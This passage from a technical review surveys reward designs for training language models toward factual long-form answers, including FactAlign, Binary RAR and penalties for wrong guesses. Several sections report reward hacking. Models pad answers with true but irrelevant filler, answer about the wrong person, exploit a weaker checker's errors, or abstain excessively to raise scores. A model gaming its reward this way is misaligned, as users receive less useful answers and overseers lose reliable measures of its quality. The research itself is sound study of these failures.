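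Used as a reward, such a gate would rule out the emptiest answers but give a model no reason to say more than the minimum. If each claim independently has a 98% chance of being grounded, an answer with five claims passes 90% of the time and one with ten passes 82% of the time. The model would therefore do best with the shortest answer that the judges accept.

### FactAlign trains on F1@100

Huang and Chen put F1@K into training. Their method, FactAlign, uses Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which needs only a label of good or bad for each answer, whereas DPO needs pairs. Let r = log[p(y)/p₀(y)], the change in an answer's log-probability since training began, and let z be the average of this change over a set of answers. Apart from constant weights, the loss is

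1 − σ(β(r − z)) for a good answer, and 1 − σ(β(z − r)) for a bad one.

Training lowers the loss by making good answers more probable and bad ones less probable, relative to the average change. An answer to a factual question counts as good if its F1@100 is above 0.75, a threshold that split the answers roughly in half.

This label strongly favors long answers. An answer with 50 claims, all supported, has an F1@100 of 0.67 and counts as bad, while an answer with 100 supported and 60 unsupported claims scores 0.77 and counts as good. Even with perfect precision, an answer needs more than 60 claims to count as good.

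FactAlign offsets this with a second set of labels for individual sentences. A sentence is labelled good only if the checker finds support for all its claims. The method applies the same kind of loss to each sentence, given the prompt and the text before it, so training discourages a sentence with an unsupported claim even when it appears in a good answer. Huang and Chen gave the sentence-level loss twice the weight of the answer-level loss. They also mixed in general preference data and repeated the process three times with new prompts and new answers from the latest model, which makes the method partly online. The checker was GPT-3.5 Turbo with passages from Wikipedia.

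The table shows results on LongFact before and after training. The numbers of correct and wrong claims are approximate because they come from multiplying published averages.

| Model | F1@100 | Precision | Correct claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 61.7 → 86.5 | 77.4% → 79.6% | 52 → 108 | 15 → 28 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 66.9 → 82.3 | 74.4% → 78.3% | 61 → 84 | 21 → 23 |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.0 → 87.3 | 71.9% → 78.5% | 87 → 104 | 34 → 29 |

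Precision rose for all three models without loss of correct content. Gemma started furthest below 100 correct claims and improved almost entirely by writing more, though its answers also contained nearly twice as many errors. Llama 3 already wrote long answers and ended up with fewer errors. Both finished just above 100 correct claims, the point where F1@100 stops rewarding additional ones. The models had not trained on biographies, but those also became longer and somewhat more precise, with FActScore rising from 57.0% to 59.8% for Gemma and from 55.0% to 62.8% for Llama 3.

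Huang and Chen also trained Gemma for a single round with parts of the method removed. Training on general preference data alone lowered its precision from 77.4% to 69.9%. Adding the answer-level labels, which are based on F1@100, made answers longer but raised precision only to 73.3%. Then adding the sentence-level labels raised it to 78.4%. Without the general preference data, the model often repeated itself and precision fell to 65.7%.

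Some of the improvement was specific to the training topics. Huang and Chen also trained on half of LongFact's topics and tested on both halves. Compared with general preference training alone, F1@100 was 7 points higher on the topics used in training and 4 points higher on the others.

The evidence on usefulness is more limited. On MT-Bench, a set of general multi-turn questions that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10, Phi-3 Mini and Llama 3 improved by less than 0.1. Gemma rose from 4.41 to 5.70, but it was the only one of the three without prior preference training, so the general data may well explain its gain. These grades show that the models remained about as good at ordinary conversation. They don't show whether readers would prefer a LongFact answer with 135 claims to one with 67. Huang and Chen's checker judged each claim only by its support in Wikipedia, so it didn't measure whether the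 extra claims were worth reading.

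## A reward for precision, detail and relevance together, 2025

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, first released in August 2025, Xilun Chen (not the Chen of FactAlign) and colleagues rewarded relevance as well as precision and detail during online training. After training, Llama-3.1-8B's precision rose by 23 percentage points and its answers contained more supported claims. A judge model slightly preferred these answers to the original model's.

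### Why online training finds flaws faster

In offline training, a model learns only from answers collected beforehand. Suppose a model pads 1% of its answers with filler claims, and these answers score highly. In an offline dataset, their share stays at 1% throughout training. In online training with four answers per prompt, a padded answer appears in about 4% of groups at first. Each time, it scores above the group's average, so the update makes padding more likely. The next round contains more padded answers, and the model can end up padding far more heavily than before training.

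Developers can also clean an offline dataset before using it, as Chen and colleagues did by keeping only pairs of similar length. In their online training, the reward had to discourage short or irrelevant answers.

In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used FActScore as a reward, offline with DPO and online with GRPO. They started from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on the output of DeepSeek's R1. GPT-4.1 then compared each trained model's answers with the starting model's on factuality and comprehensiveness. Recall in the table is S/64, capped at 1.

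| Training | FActScore | LongFact precision | LongFact recall | LongFact win rate | Factory win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7% | 76.0% | 40.3% | – | – |
| Offline, FActScore | 53.0% | 76.5% | 40.7% | 47.2% | 44.4% |
| Online, FActScore | 57.6% | 78.0% | 40.6% | 29.6% | 30.2% |
| Online, FActScore and number of claims | 53.9% | 75.7% | 65.2% | 70.3% | 61.5% |

When FActScore was the only reward, online training raised the score about twice as much as offline training did, but the judge preferred the resulting answers only 30% of the time. Li and colleagues argue that models trained this way learn to say less and lose a lot of recall, but their figures for this starting model only weakly support that explanation. Recall fell from 50% to 47% on one benchmark, LongWiki, and did not fall on the other two. On LongFact, answers had about 26 supported claims both before and after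 training, so something other than a loss of correct detail must explain the judge's preference. The online run may also have moved the model further from its starting point than the offline run did. If so, training on fresh answers would explain only part of the gap between the two runs.

### Checking 16,000 answers

Online training can't take its next step until every new answer has a score, so a slow checker slows training. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that for a typical answer of 14 sentences, VeriScore makes 14 calls to a language model to extract claims, 23 Google searches, and 23 more calls to check the claims against the results. This takes about 100 seconds.

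Chen and colleagues report that checking an answer took two minutes on average. They sampled four answers to each of about 4,000 training prompts, and checking all 16,000 answers one after another would have taken 22 days.

Most of these calls don't depend on one another, so Chen and colleagues ran them at the same time. They sent all the sentences of an answer to the extractor in one batch, ran the searches in parallel, and then verified all the claims in another batch. Eight copies of Llama-3.3-70B did the extraction and verification, and the average time fell to under five seconds per answer. The amount of work stayed the same, however, and the checker needed 32 H100 processors, compared with 40 for training the model and generating its answers.

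Li and colleagues found that, in each training step, their model took about 35 seconds to write 512 answers and FActScore took 1,056 seconds to score them. They therefore replaced the searches with small trained models, which cut the scoring time to 127 seconds.

Rajendhran and colleagues also used a trained model to save time. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to read a whole answer with search results, then list and label all the claims in a single call. This was 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore. The two checkers' scores had a correlation of 0.94 across models but only 0.80 across individual answers, which matter more for a reward. The fine-tuned model gave 66% of VeriScore's claims the same label, gave 18% a different one and missed 15%.

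During online training, a model can exploit a checker's mistakes as well as flaws in the reward formula. This is a form of reward hacking, which means raising a reward without achieving what it was meant to encourage. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied it on medical and science questions, where checkers judged whether answers met each criterion on a list. The weaker checker, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a stronger panel on 76 to 82% of judgments. The reward it gave rose sharply during training, while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. A checker that agreed with the panel on 92% of judgments reduced the problem but did not remove it.

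As a partial precaution, Chen and colleagues evaluated their finished models with VeriScore's original extractor and verifier instead of the Llama model that had supplied the reward. A model that had only learned to exploit the Llama checker's mistakes would probably have done worse on this test. But both versions count a supported filler claim as a success, so switching checkers does not guard against filler.

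### The three terms

An answer with S supported claims out of T gets the reward

S/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μJ,

where J is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one by the original model, and 0 if it doesn't. The constants λ and μ set the weight of detail and relevance. The model has to write its reasoning first and then its answer, each between the right markers, and any output that breaks this format gets −1 instead. Since the three terms can't be negative, a malformed answer is always the worst result. VeriScore checks only the final answer, so false statements in the reasoning cost nothing.

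The first term is precision with 1 added to the denominator. Chen and colleagues added the 1 to avoid dividing by zero when an answer contains no claims, but it also changes which answers score best. The single statement that Bridget Moynahan is an actress now scores 1/2, while her biography, with six of nine claims supported, scores 6/10. Amatya and colleagues point out that, at any fixed precision above zero, this term rises with the number of claims.

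To see how far this goes, suppose the model can add a claim with chance q of being supported. The expected value of the first term rises if

(S + q)/(T + 2) > S/(T + 1),

which simplifies to q > S/(T + 1). The bar for a new claim is therefore the current value of the term, which is slightly lower than the answer's precision. For an answer with 4 of 5 claims supported, the bar is 0.67 rather than 0.80. For one with 32 of 40 supported, it is 0.78, so the extra 1 makes little difference to a long answer.

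The second term rewards detail directly. The logarithm makes each additional supported claim worth less than the one before, so going from 10 to 20 supported claims adds about three times as much reward as going from 40 to 50. The table applies the first two terms to the earlier example of ten claims, again using the expected number of supported claims as S, and natural logarithms.

| Claims stated | Expected supported | Precision | S/(T + 1) | S/(T + 1) + 0.1 log(1 + S) |
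|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | **0.980** | 0.490 | 0.558 |
| 3 | 2.83 | 0.943 | 0.708 | 0.842 |
| 5 | 4.48 | 0.896 | **0.747** | 0.917 |
| 6 | 5.18 | 0.863 | 0.740 | **0.922** |
| 7 | 5.78 | 0.826 | 0.723 | 0.914 |
| 8 | 6.28 | 0.785 | 0.698 | 0.896 |
| 10 | 6.78 | 0.678 | 0.616 | 0.822 |

Precision is highest with one claim, but the first term alone is highest with five. Adding the detail term raises the best number of claims only to six when λ = 0.1 and leaves it at five when λ = 0.01. The 1 in the denominator therefore provides most of the protection against very short answers.

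For the third term, the original Llama-3.1-8B acts as the judge. It writes its own answer to the question, then decides whether that answer or the trained model's is better. Its instructions are to ignore length and not to verify facts. A well-written but false answer can therefore win the comparison, and factual accuracy is left to the first term. Chen and colleagues chose this judge partly for convenience, since one prompt to one model produces both the comparison answer and the verdict. They did not try a stronger judge.

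With μ = 0.1, winning the comparison adds as much to the reward as ten percentage points of precision. For an answer with 40 claims, that equals turning about four unsupported claims into supported ones.

### Results on six benchmarks

Chen and colleagues first tried to pick out factual questions from real chatbot conversations, but the language model they used for sorting produced noisy results. They therefore had Llama 4 write new questions, such as how credit card interest works or why some materials conduct electricity better than others.

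Online training began from the fine-tuned model described earlier. The prompt used to generate that model's training answers included worked examples that left out uncertain details. In one example, about the 1886 Haymarket riot in Chicago, the reasoning lists 7:30 pm as the likely start of the rally but marks it as uncertain, and the answer omits it. Some of the trained model's caution may therefore come from these examples rather than the reward.

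The table compares the original Llama-3.1-8B with the main online model, which Chen and colleagues trained with λ = 0 and μ = 0.1. GPT-4o judged the win rate against the original model.

| Benchmark | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 60.0 → 79.4 | 36.8 → 37.2 | 65.2 |
| FAVA | 48.3 → 70.3 | 30.7 → 30.8 | 51.3 |
| AlpacaFact | 60.2 → 79.7 | 30.7 → 36.9 | 50.4 |
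| Biography | 25.9 → 47.1 | 10.3 → 14.8 | 59.8 |
| Factory-Hard | 22.2 → 54.8 | 7.8 → 20.2 | 47.1 |
| FactBench-Hard | 53.3 → 77.1 | 28.3 → 34.3 | 52.8 |
| Published average | 45.0 → 68.1 | 23.5 → 29.0 | 54.4 |

Precision rose by about 20 points or more on every benchmark, and the number of supported claims did not fall on any of them. Unsupported claims per answer fell from 22.1 to 10.8. Chen and colleagues report a 23% increase in supported claims, based on an average of 23.5 for the original model. However, that model's six figures for supported claims average 24.1, which would make the increase 20%.

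The increase was also uneven: supported claims hardly changed on LongFact and FAVA but rose from 7.8 to 20.2 on Factory-Hard. The model had no search tool, so the additional claims had to come from knowledge it already had. Some may be relevant facts that the original model left out, but others may be filler, which would fit the win rate of 47.1% on Factory-Hard, the lowest of the six. On Biography, where the increase was smaller, the judge preferred the new answers 59.8% of the time.

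DPO on length-matched pairs had reached almost the same precision, but with an average win rate of only 37.8%. The abstract that Chen and colleagues published in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, reports that online training caused no loss of overall helpfulness. This claim is based on GPT-4o's judgments, since no people read or rated the answers. The comparison also somewhat favours the new model, because the third term of the reward had trained it to beat the same original model according to a judge model. That judge was a different model from GPT-4o and had different instructions, which makes the result more convincing than a win rate from the training judge would be.

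Chen and colleagues print two answers about Bellevue Hospital in New York. In the original model's answer, the physician John Watts founded the hospital in 1738, and its emergency department has more than 170,000 visits a year. The answer also lists the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as a Bellevue psychiatrist and describes an 1839 riot that killed 13 patients. The trained model's answer contains none of these inventions. It gives the founding year as 1736, adds the hospital's address, and calls the emergency department one of the busiest in the city without giving a number of visits.

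The new answer is clearly more reliable, but it is also padded. It gives the founding year and the address twice, adds that a busy emergency department indicates a "critical role in urgent care", and notes that Bellevue, like many healthcare facilities, played a part in the response to COVID-19. In the reasoning before the answer, the model writes that it has "verified" the address before. No lookup took place, so such checks are only more text generated from memory.

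### More supported claims and a lower win rate

Chen and colleagues also trained models with parts of the reward removed. The figures below are averages over the six benchmarks. The second row shows the fine-tuned model from which online training began.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported | Unsupported | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
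| None (after fine-tuning) | – | – | 55.9% | 17.5 | – | 51.0% |
| Precision term only | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

When the model was trained with the precision term alone, its answers had 6.5 more supported claims than the original model's and 12.5 more than the fine-tuned model's. The total number of claims fell from about 46 to 40 compared with the original model, but only because there were fewer unsupported ones. These results don't match the introduction, where Chen and colleagues write that a model rewarded only for factuality learned to give much shorter and less detailed answers. The shorter answers may have appeared in early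 experiments, possibly with a different version of the reward, but the paper gives no figures for them.

The win rate in the judge's comparisons fell from 51.0% after fine-tuning to 43.5%. Chen and colleagues conclude that some of the added facts were less relevant to the question. This is plausible, because filler can raise the first term of the reward. An answer with 18 of 31 claims supported scores 0.56 on that term, and adding 12 safe general statements raises it to 0.68. But Chen and colleagues did not count filler claims, so the evidence for irrelevance is the win rate and their own reading of the answers.

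Adding the detail term with λ = 0.01 raised both precision and the number of supported claims, but the win rate fell to 36.9%. When Chen and colleagues looked more closely at the answers, they found that true but general filler statements had inflated both precision and the claim count. One would normally expect rewarding detail to lower precision, because a model has to state less certain facts to say more. Filler lets it add claims without losing precision, since there are almost unlimited true general statements to add.

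The detail term can hardly have caused such a large change directly. Going from 30.0 to 38.3 supported claims adds only 0.0024 to the reward through that term, while the 4.8-point rise in precision adds about 0.048. The two runs may have differed partly by chance, and Chen and colleagues don't report repeated runs that would show how much results vary.

Adding the relevance term to the precision term raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4%, but lowered precision by 1.6 points and the number of supported claims by one per answer. These losses are small, which suggests that most of the gain in precision didn't depend on filler.

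With all three terms and λ = 0.01, answers gained another 3.8 supported claims and 2.0 unsupported ones, and the win rate stayed just above 50%. Chen and colleagues consider this setting a reasonable choice for users who want more detail. With λ = 0.1, answers had 15.2 more supported claims and 6.2 more unsupported ones than the main model's. The additional claims were about as accurate as the rest, so precision barely changed, but the win rate fell to 45.7%. This drop suggests that GPT-4o does not simply favor longer answers with more correct facts.

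Li and colleagues got the opposite result. When they added the number of claims to a FActScore reward, the win rate on LongFact rose from 29.6% to 70.3%. They told their judge to consider comprehensiveness, whereas Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o judge how well each answer followed the user's instruction. Li and colleagues' model also started with fewer supported claims on LongFact, about 26 compared with 37 for Llama-3.1-8B, so it may have had more relevant facts left to add. A reward for detail can therefore improve answers that leave out too much, but it keeps rewarding additional claims after the useful ones have been included.

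The main model has λ = 0, which removes the explicit reward for detail, so its headline results come from training on only the smoothed precision term and the judge's verdict. Its additional detail also came from these two terms. Later work, such as *Only Say What You Know*, which uses the method as a baseline, still describes it as having all three terms.

### Immigration law in place of a biography

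The reply about Leon Wildes shows that filler can completely replace an answer. The model said that details of his work were not readily available and listed facts about immigration law. A useful answer would have mentioned that Wildes defended John Lennon against deportation in the 1970s.

Amatya and colleagues found similar answers in their own shorter re-run, which did not reproduce the published gains. They left the relevance term out of their first run and asked the resulting model for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. The answer contained a description of what garden designers do, between two disclaimers of any knowledge of Suarez. VeriScore counted claims such as "Garden designers consider the soil type when designing gardens" as supported, and the answer scored 0.93 on the first term. A request for a biography of the New Zealander Rangi Te Kanawa produced facts about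 the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa, which scored 0.67.

Whether a relevance term of 0.1 can prevent this depends on how many correct claims the model can make about the subject. Take an answer with 28 of 40 claims supported, which scores 0.68 on the first term. If padding makes the answer lose the judge's comparison, it takes about 19 filler claims to make up for the lost 0.1. With λ = 0.1, 12 are enough, which may be why the win rate fell below 50% at that setting.

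When the model knows nothing reliable about a person, the relevance term is far too weak to prevent it from earning more by guessing or changing the subject than by admitting ignorance. A plain "I don't know" contains no claims, so it scores 0/(0 + 1) = 0 on the first term and can earn at most 0.1 from the judge. On the same first term, a single true statement about garden designers earns 0.5, and an invented biography with 20 claims, four of which happen to be supported, earns 4/21, or 0.19.

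## Rewarding only answers with no errors, late 2025

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2026) describes Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR), a training method released in October 2025. An answer gets a reward of 1 if a verifier finds nothing in it that contradicts the retrieved evidence, and 0 otherwise. A plain "I don't know" therefore earns the maximum, compared with at most 0.1 under the reward of Chen and colleagues.

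### One verdict on the whole answer

The researchers took requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and kept those that called for checkable facts. Before training, they searched Google for each request, stored up to ten web pages, and dropped requests with fewer than three reliable pages. During training, they gave a language model, Qwen3-32B, the complete answer and eight passages from these pages, and it returned a single verdict on the answer.

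The verifier checks for contradictions, a much more lenient test than checking for support. It is instructed to accept information that the passages don't mention and not to treat omissions as errors. In Song and colleagues' sample of checked claims, search results contradicted only 3% but failed to support 45%. If claims failed independently at those rates, an answer with 25 claims would have a 47% chance of containing no contradiction and practically no chance of having every claim supported. The lenient test therefore makes an all-or-nothing reward workable for long answers, but it can also let an invented detail about an obscure person pass because no page mentions the matter.

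Filler claims can't raise this reward. True statements about television raised the precision of the Moynahan biography, but under Binary RAR they would leave an answer with errors at 0 and one without errors at 1. However, a correct answer about the wrong subject also gets 1.

The table applies the reward to the earlier example of ten claims, assuming that errors are independent and that the verifier catches every one.

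| Claims stated | Expected correct | Expected precision | Expected binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (abstains) | 0 | – | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| 3 | 2.83 | 0.943 | 0.838 |
| 5 | 4.48 | 0.896 | 0.570 |
| 8 | 6.28 | 0.785 | 0.120 |
| 10 | 6.78 | 0.678 | 0.007 |

Going from one claim to five lowers precision by 8 points but binary reward by 41. A real verifier misses some errors, so actual rewards would be higher, but adding a claim can never improve an answer's chance of passing. On its own, the binary reward encourages saying nothing even more strongly than precision encourages short answers.

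Training samples eight answers to each prompt. If all eight stated ten claims, there would be a 94% chance that every answer failed, in which case a method that compares answers within a group, such as GRPO, would get no training signal. If one of the eight were an abstention, it would probably be the only success and the only answer reinforced.

### The KL penalty and the pull towards silence

Binary RAR relies on the KL penalty to preserve content. The ideal outcome of training scales each answer's probability by e^(r/β), as before, so all error-free answers get the same factor. A detailed, error-free biography therefore stays as likely, relative to an error-free one-liner or an "I don't know", as it was before training. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* presents the theoretical result that training lowers the probability of answers with errors and preserves the relative probabilities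 of the rest.

The result is limited by its assumption that the model can distinguish its error-free answers from the others. If the model is uncertain about its five best claims, training can't raise the probability of only the correct versions. It instead shifts probability between that kind of answer, which receives an average reward of 0.57, and abstaining, which receives 1. At the optimum, the odds of abstaining grow by a factor of e^(0.43/β), or about 74 when β = 0.1.

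The researchers used much smaller values of β. In one ablation, they set it to 0.001, and the model learned to write brief, uninformative answers. These contained few hallucinations, but the model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell. Raising β to 0.003 kept the answers informative. The summary for general readers in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* nevertheless states that models can't cheat by giving vaguer or shorter answers. At best, that is true only when the reward is combined with a strong enough penalty.

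*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) offers an explanation for such failures. By its formula, a β of 0.23 is already low enough for an ideal model to go from 10% valid answers to 90%. With a much weaker penalty, training pushes a real model to make every answer valid. It tends to do this by putting nearly all the probability on a few valid answers, which is easier than reproducing their full variety. Dymetman illustrates this with a tiny model that writes sequences of three symbols, which are valid if the first and last symbols match. The model can see only the previous symbol. At β = 0.2, it gave 97% of the probability to three of the nine valid sequences, and at β = 0.1 it gave 97% to just one. Dymetman treats the general argument as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem. For factual questions, the few safe outputs would probably be vague and short answers.

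Taken literally, the formulas also imply that the 0.003 penalty is too weak to protect an uncertain five-claim answer. Limited training probably helped too, because the trained model was still far from the ideal outcome, with about five wrong claims in each biography.

### Results on Qwen3-8B

The researchers compared Binary RAR with other ways of training Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model. The long-form hallucination rate below is 100% minus precision, averaged over biographies and a set of questions about mostly rare people, places and computing topics. The short-form rate is the share of questions the model answered wrongly, with declined questions counted in the total. The AlpacaEval figures are win rates adjusted for the judge's preference for long answers.

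| Training | Long-form hallucination rate | Short-form hallucination rate | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
| Fine-tuning on high-precision answers | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7% |
| DPO on precision | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0% |
| Online, judge model's score | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0% |
| Online, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
| Online, Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |

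Training on VeriScore reduced long-form hallucinations almost as much as training on Binary RAR, but it lowered the model's AlpacaEval win rate by 12.5 points, compared with 0.8 for Binary RAR. The researchers had already stopped the VeriScore run at 1,000 steps instead of the usual 2,000 because more training made the model less helpful. The smaller Qwen3-4B started with a win rate of 41.7%, which fell less under VeriScore, to 38.4%, and rose to 43.0% under Binary RAR.

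Training on a judge model's score made hallucinations more common in long answers and slightly less common in short ones, and barely improved the win rate. In one published example, correcting the factual error in an answer raised the judge's score by only 0.1, so training on that score would have given a model little reward for the correction. This is only one example, but it is consistent with the judge's preference for QwQ's less precise answers over Qwen 2.5's.

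On biographies, Binary RAR reduced the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims went from 8.8 to 8.6. Randomly cutting the same number of claims would have left about 4 correct ones. The model was therefore much better than chance at choosing which claims to drop, although the correct claims may not be the same ones or equally useful. General answers on AlpacaEval also became shorter, and the unadjusted win rate stayed at about 59%.

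For short questions, "I don't know" earns the same reward as a correct answer. PopQA contains questions about people and things of varying fame, and GPQA contains graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The table gives shares of all questions before and after training. The correct shares are calculated from the published error and accuracy figures.

| Outcome | PopQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
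| Correct | 20.4% → 18.0% | 48.8% → 44.2% |
| Wrong | 71.2% → 26.8% | 50.0% → 28.3% |
| Abstained | 8.4% → 55.2% | 1.2% → 27.5% |

On PopQA, the model gave up one correct answer for about every 18 wrong ones it avoided, a trade most users would accept. On GPQA, it avoided fewer than five wrong answers for each correct one it gave up. The model retained its knowledge, and when the researchers required it to answer every question, its accuracy was slightly higher than before training, at 20.6% on PopQA and 48.8% on GPQA.

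### The dispute over partial credit

The researchers blame the fall in AlpacaEval on partial credit, a reward that rises with the share of supported claims. They argue that this rewards a model for adding correct but irrelevant facts, or for replacing informative details with trivially true generalities. Chen and colleagues had found the same problem, but kept partial credit and added a relevance term.

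The VeriScore baseline appears to have had no relevance term. The researchers describe its reward as the percentage of supported claims, and their appendix gives prompts for extracting and verifying claims in VeriScore training but none for judging relevance. The experiment therefore shows that Binary RAR preserves helpfulness better than plain precision does, but not that it is better than the reward used by Chen and colleagues. Their model also lost to its starting point when trained without a relevance term, but beat it when trained with one.

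Three more ablations test which parts of Binary RAR matter. Converting VeriScore to a binary reward with a threshold of 0.5 still reduced helpfulness, so a binary reward isn't enough. Rewarding the share of claims that the evidence did not contradict led the model to write correct but less relevant statements, so checking for contradictions isn't enough either. When the verifier rated whole answers from 0 to 10, the model exploited the verifier's bias towards certain styles. The researchers conclude that the reward has to be binary and judge the whole answer, though none of these variants had a relevance term.

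A relevance term may also be too weak to discourage filler claims, since Amatya and colleagues found that the full reward of Chen and colleagues still rose with the number of such claims. *Only Say What You Know* provides a more direct comparison, using the version of partial credit with detail and relevance terms. The scores are F1@K averaged over five sets of long-form questions.

| Model | Before training | Partial credit with added terms | Binary RAR |
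|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.60 | 59.93 | 59.73 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.63 | 65.16 | 65.76 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.49 | 69.15 | 68.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.51 | 67.95 | 68.10 |

The two rewards' F1@K scores never differ by more than 0.7 points, and each reward scores higher on two models, so neither is clearly better at balancing precision and detail. F1@K gives filler claims full credit, though, so the comparison doesn't show which reward produces more relevant answers. Binary RAR hardly changed Qwen3-8B's F1@K, which could happen if shorter answers gained precision but lost recall.

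### Every claim supported, without a KL penalty

In December 2025, researchers at Peking University and the electronics company Xiaomi published a stricter all-or-nothing reward. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, require the reference documents to support every claim in a long answer. The documents come with the question in some training tasks, while in others only the checker sees them. The reward is

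F − 0.2 × (format penalty) − 0.2 × (density penalty),

where F is 1 if every claim is supported and 0 otherwise. The density penalty is 1 for an answer that gives only what the question needs, 0.5 for one with some relevant additions, and 0 for a comprehensive one.

Adding detail can thus recover at most 0.2, so it raises the average reward only if it lowers the chance of an error-free answer by less than 20 percentage points. In the ten-claim example, going from one claim to three lowers that chance by 14 points, and going to five lowers it by 41. If only the five-claim answer counted as comprehensive, it would earn 0.57 on average, while the single claim would earn 0.78 despite the full density penalty. Wang and colleagues also removed the KL penalty, so nothing in the objective kept answers close to their original length.

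They trained Xiaomi's MiMo-7B and Qwen3-4B online for 140 steps. The table shows results for the version they adopted, in which the model summarises its reasoning and the checker verifies the summary. Multiplying the published claim counts by claim accuracy gives the numbers of correct and wrong claims per answer.

| Model and benchmark | Error-free answers | Correct claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|
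| MiMo, FACTS Grounding | 35.0% → 79.4% | 12.1 → 5.1 | 2.1 → 0.3 |
| MiMo, LongFact | 32.0% → 51.5% | 19.7 → 14.5 | 3.6 → 1.4 |
| MiMo, biographies | 1.0% → 10.0% | 3.8 → 3.1 | 15.9 → 8.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, FACTS Grounding | 47.1% → 79.4% | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, LongFact | 38.0% → 73.0% | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, biographies | 5.0% → 44.2% | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |

On LongFact, Qwen3-4B's answers lost an average of six correct claims and about two wrong ones. On FACTS Grounding, where the model is given the source document, MiMo lost more than half of its correct claims. The results look much better on biographies, because the untrained models invented most of what they wrote about people and had little correct content to lose. The counts that show Binary RAR preserving correct claims also come from biographies, where about 70% of the original claims were wrong, so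 they are weak evidence about subjects on which a model is usually accurate.

Refusals account for part of the rise in error-free answers, because a refusal makes no claims and so counts as correct. Wang and colleagues found that the trained Qwen3-4B refused about 30% of the biography requests. In a separate test on unanswerable questions, they trained a model with an instruction to admit ignorance in half of the prompts. When they left the instruction out of the test prompts, the model identified none of the questions as unanswerable.

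Wang and colleagues also tried partial credit in place of the all-or-nothing score. Partial credit gave marginally higher claim accuracy and little advantage in the share of error-free answers, so in their setting the choice between the two scores mattered less for accuracy than one might expect from the Binary RAR experiments. They did not compare how useful the answers were.

Wang and colleagues then tested two other ways to discourage short answers. One rewarded the model when a judge found its answer more informative than the original model's, regardless of accuracy. This hardly increased the number of claims. They suspect that the judge still preferred the shorter answers because the original ones contained so many hallucinations. The other reward was the number of claims divided by the number in the original model's answer, capped at 1. Answers became longer, but accuracy was the lowest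 of the methods compared on all three benchmarks. False claims raise that ratio as much as true ones, so the model could earn the reward without adding any correct detail.

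## Pricing wrong claims and answering within the model's knowledge, 2025 to 2026

An all-or-nothing reward treats an answer with one error the same as an answer with twenty, and plain precision gives no credit for a second correct claim. Neither specifies how many correct claims make up for a wrong one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposed stating the penalty for an error explicitly, mainly for questions with a single right answer.

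### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology point out that some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it has hardly seen in its training text. By their analysis, if 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this training alone, even if the text contains no errors. Later training could teach the model to say when it doesn't know, but they argue that the usual tests discourage this.

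Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other response, including "I don't know". Guessing therefore scores higher on average than admitting ignorance whenever the guess has any chance of being right, even the 1 in 365 chance of a randomly guessed birthday. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, and they suspect that admitting ignorance may score lower on it than a fair answer containing hallucinations.

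Their remedy is to print a confidence threshold t in the instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Answering then pays on average if

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) > 0.

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. A wrong answer loses 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 (Kalai and colleagues print 2, which doesn't fit their formula) and 9 points at t = 0.9. At t = 0, the rule is ordinary accuracy grading.

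Some national exams and earlier hallucination tests already deduct points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions should state the penalty. If a test doesn't state it, the best-scoring model depends on the penalty, with high penalties favoring cautious models and low penalties favoring those that answer more readily. If the test states it, a single model can do best at every confidence threshold t by answering exactly the questions on which its confidence exceeds t.

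Multiplying the points by 1 − t and adding t gives an equivalent rule, in which a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns t and a wrong answer earns 0. Binary RAR gives abstentions the full reward, so it corresponds to t = 1. This helps explain why it led Qwen3-8B to decline more than half of the PopQA questions.

### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

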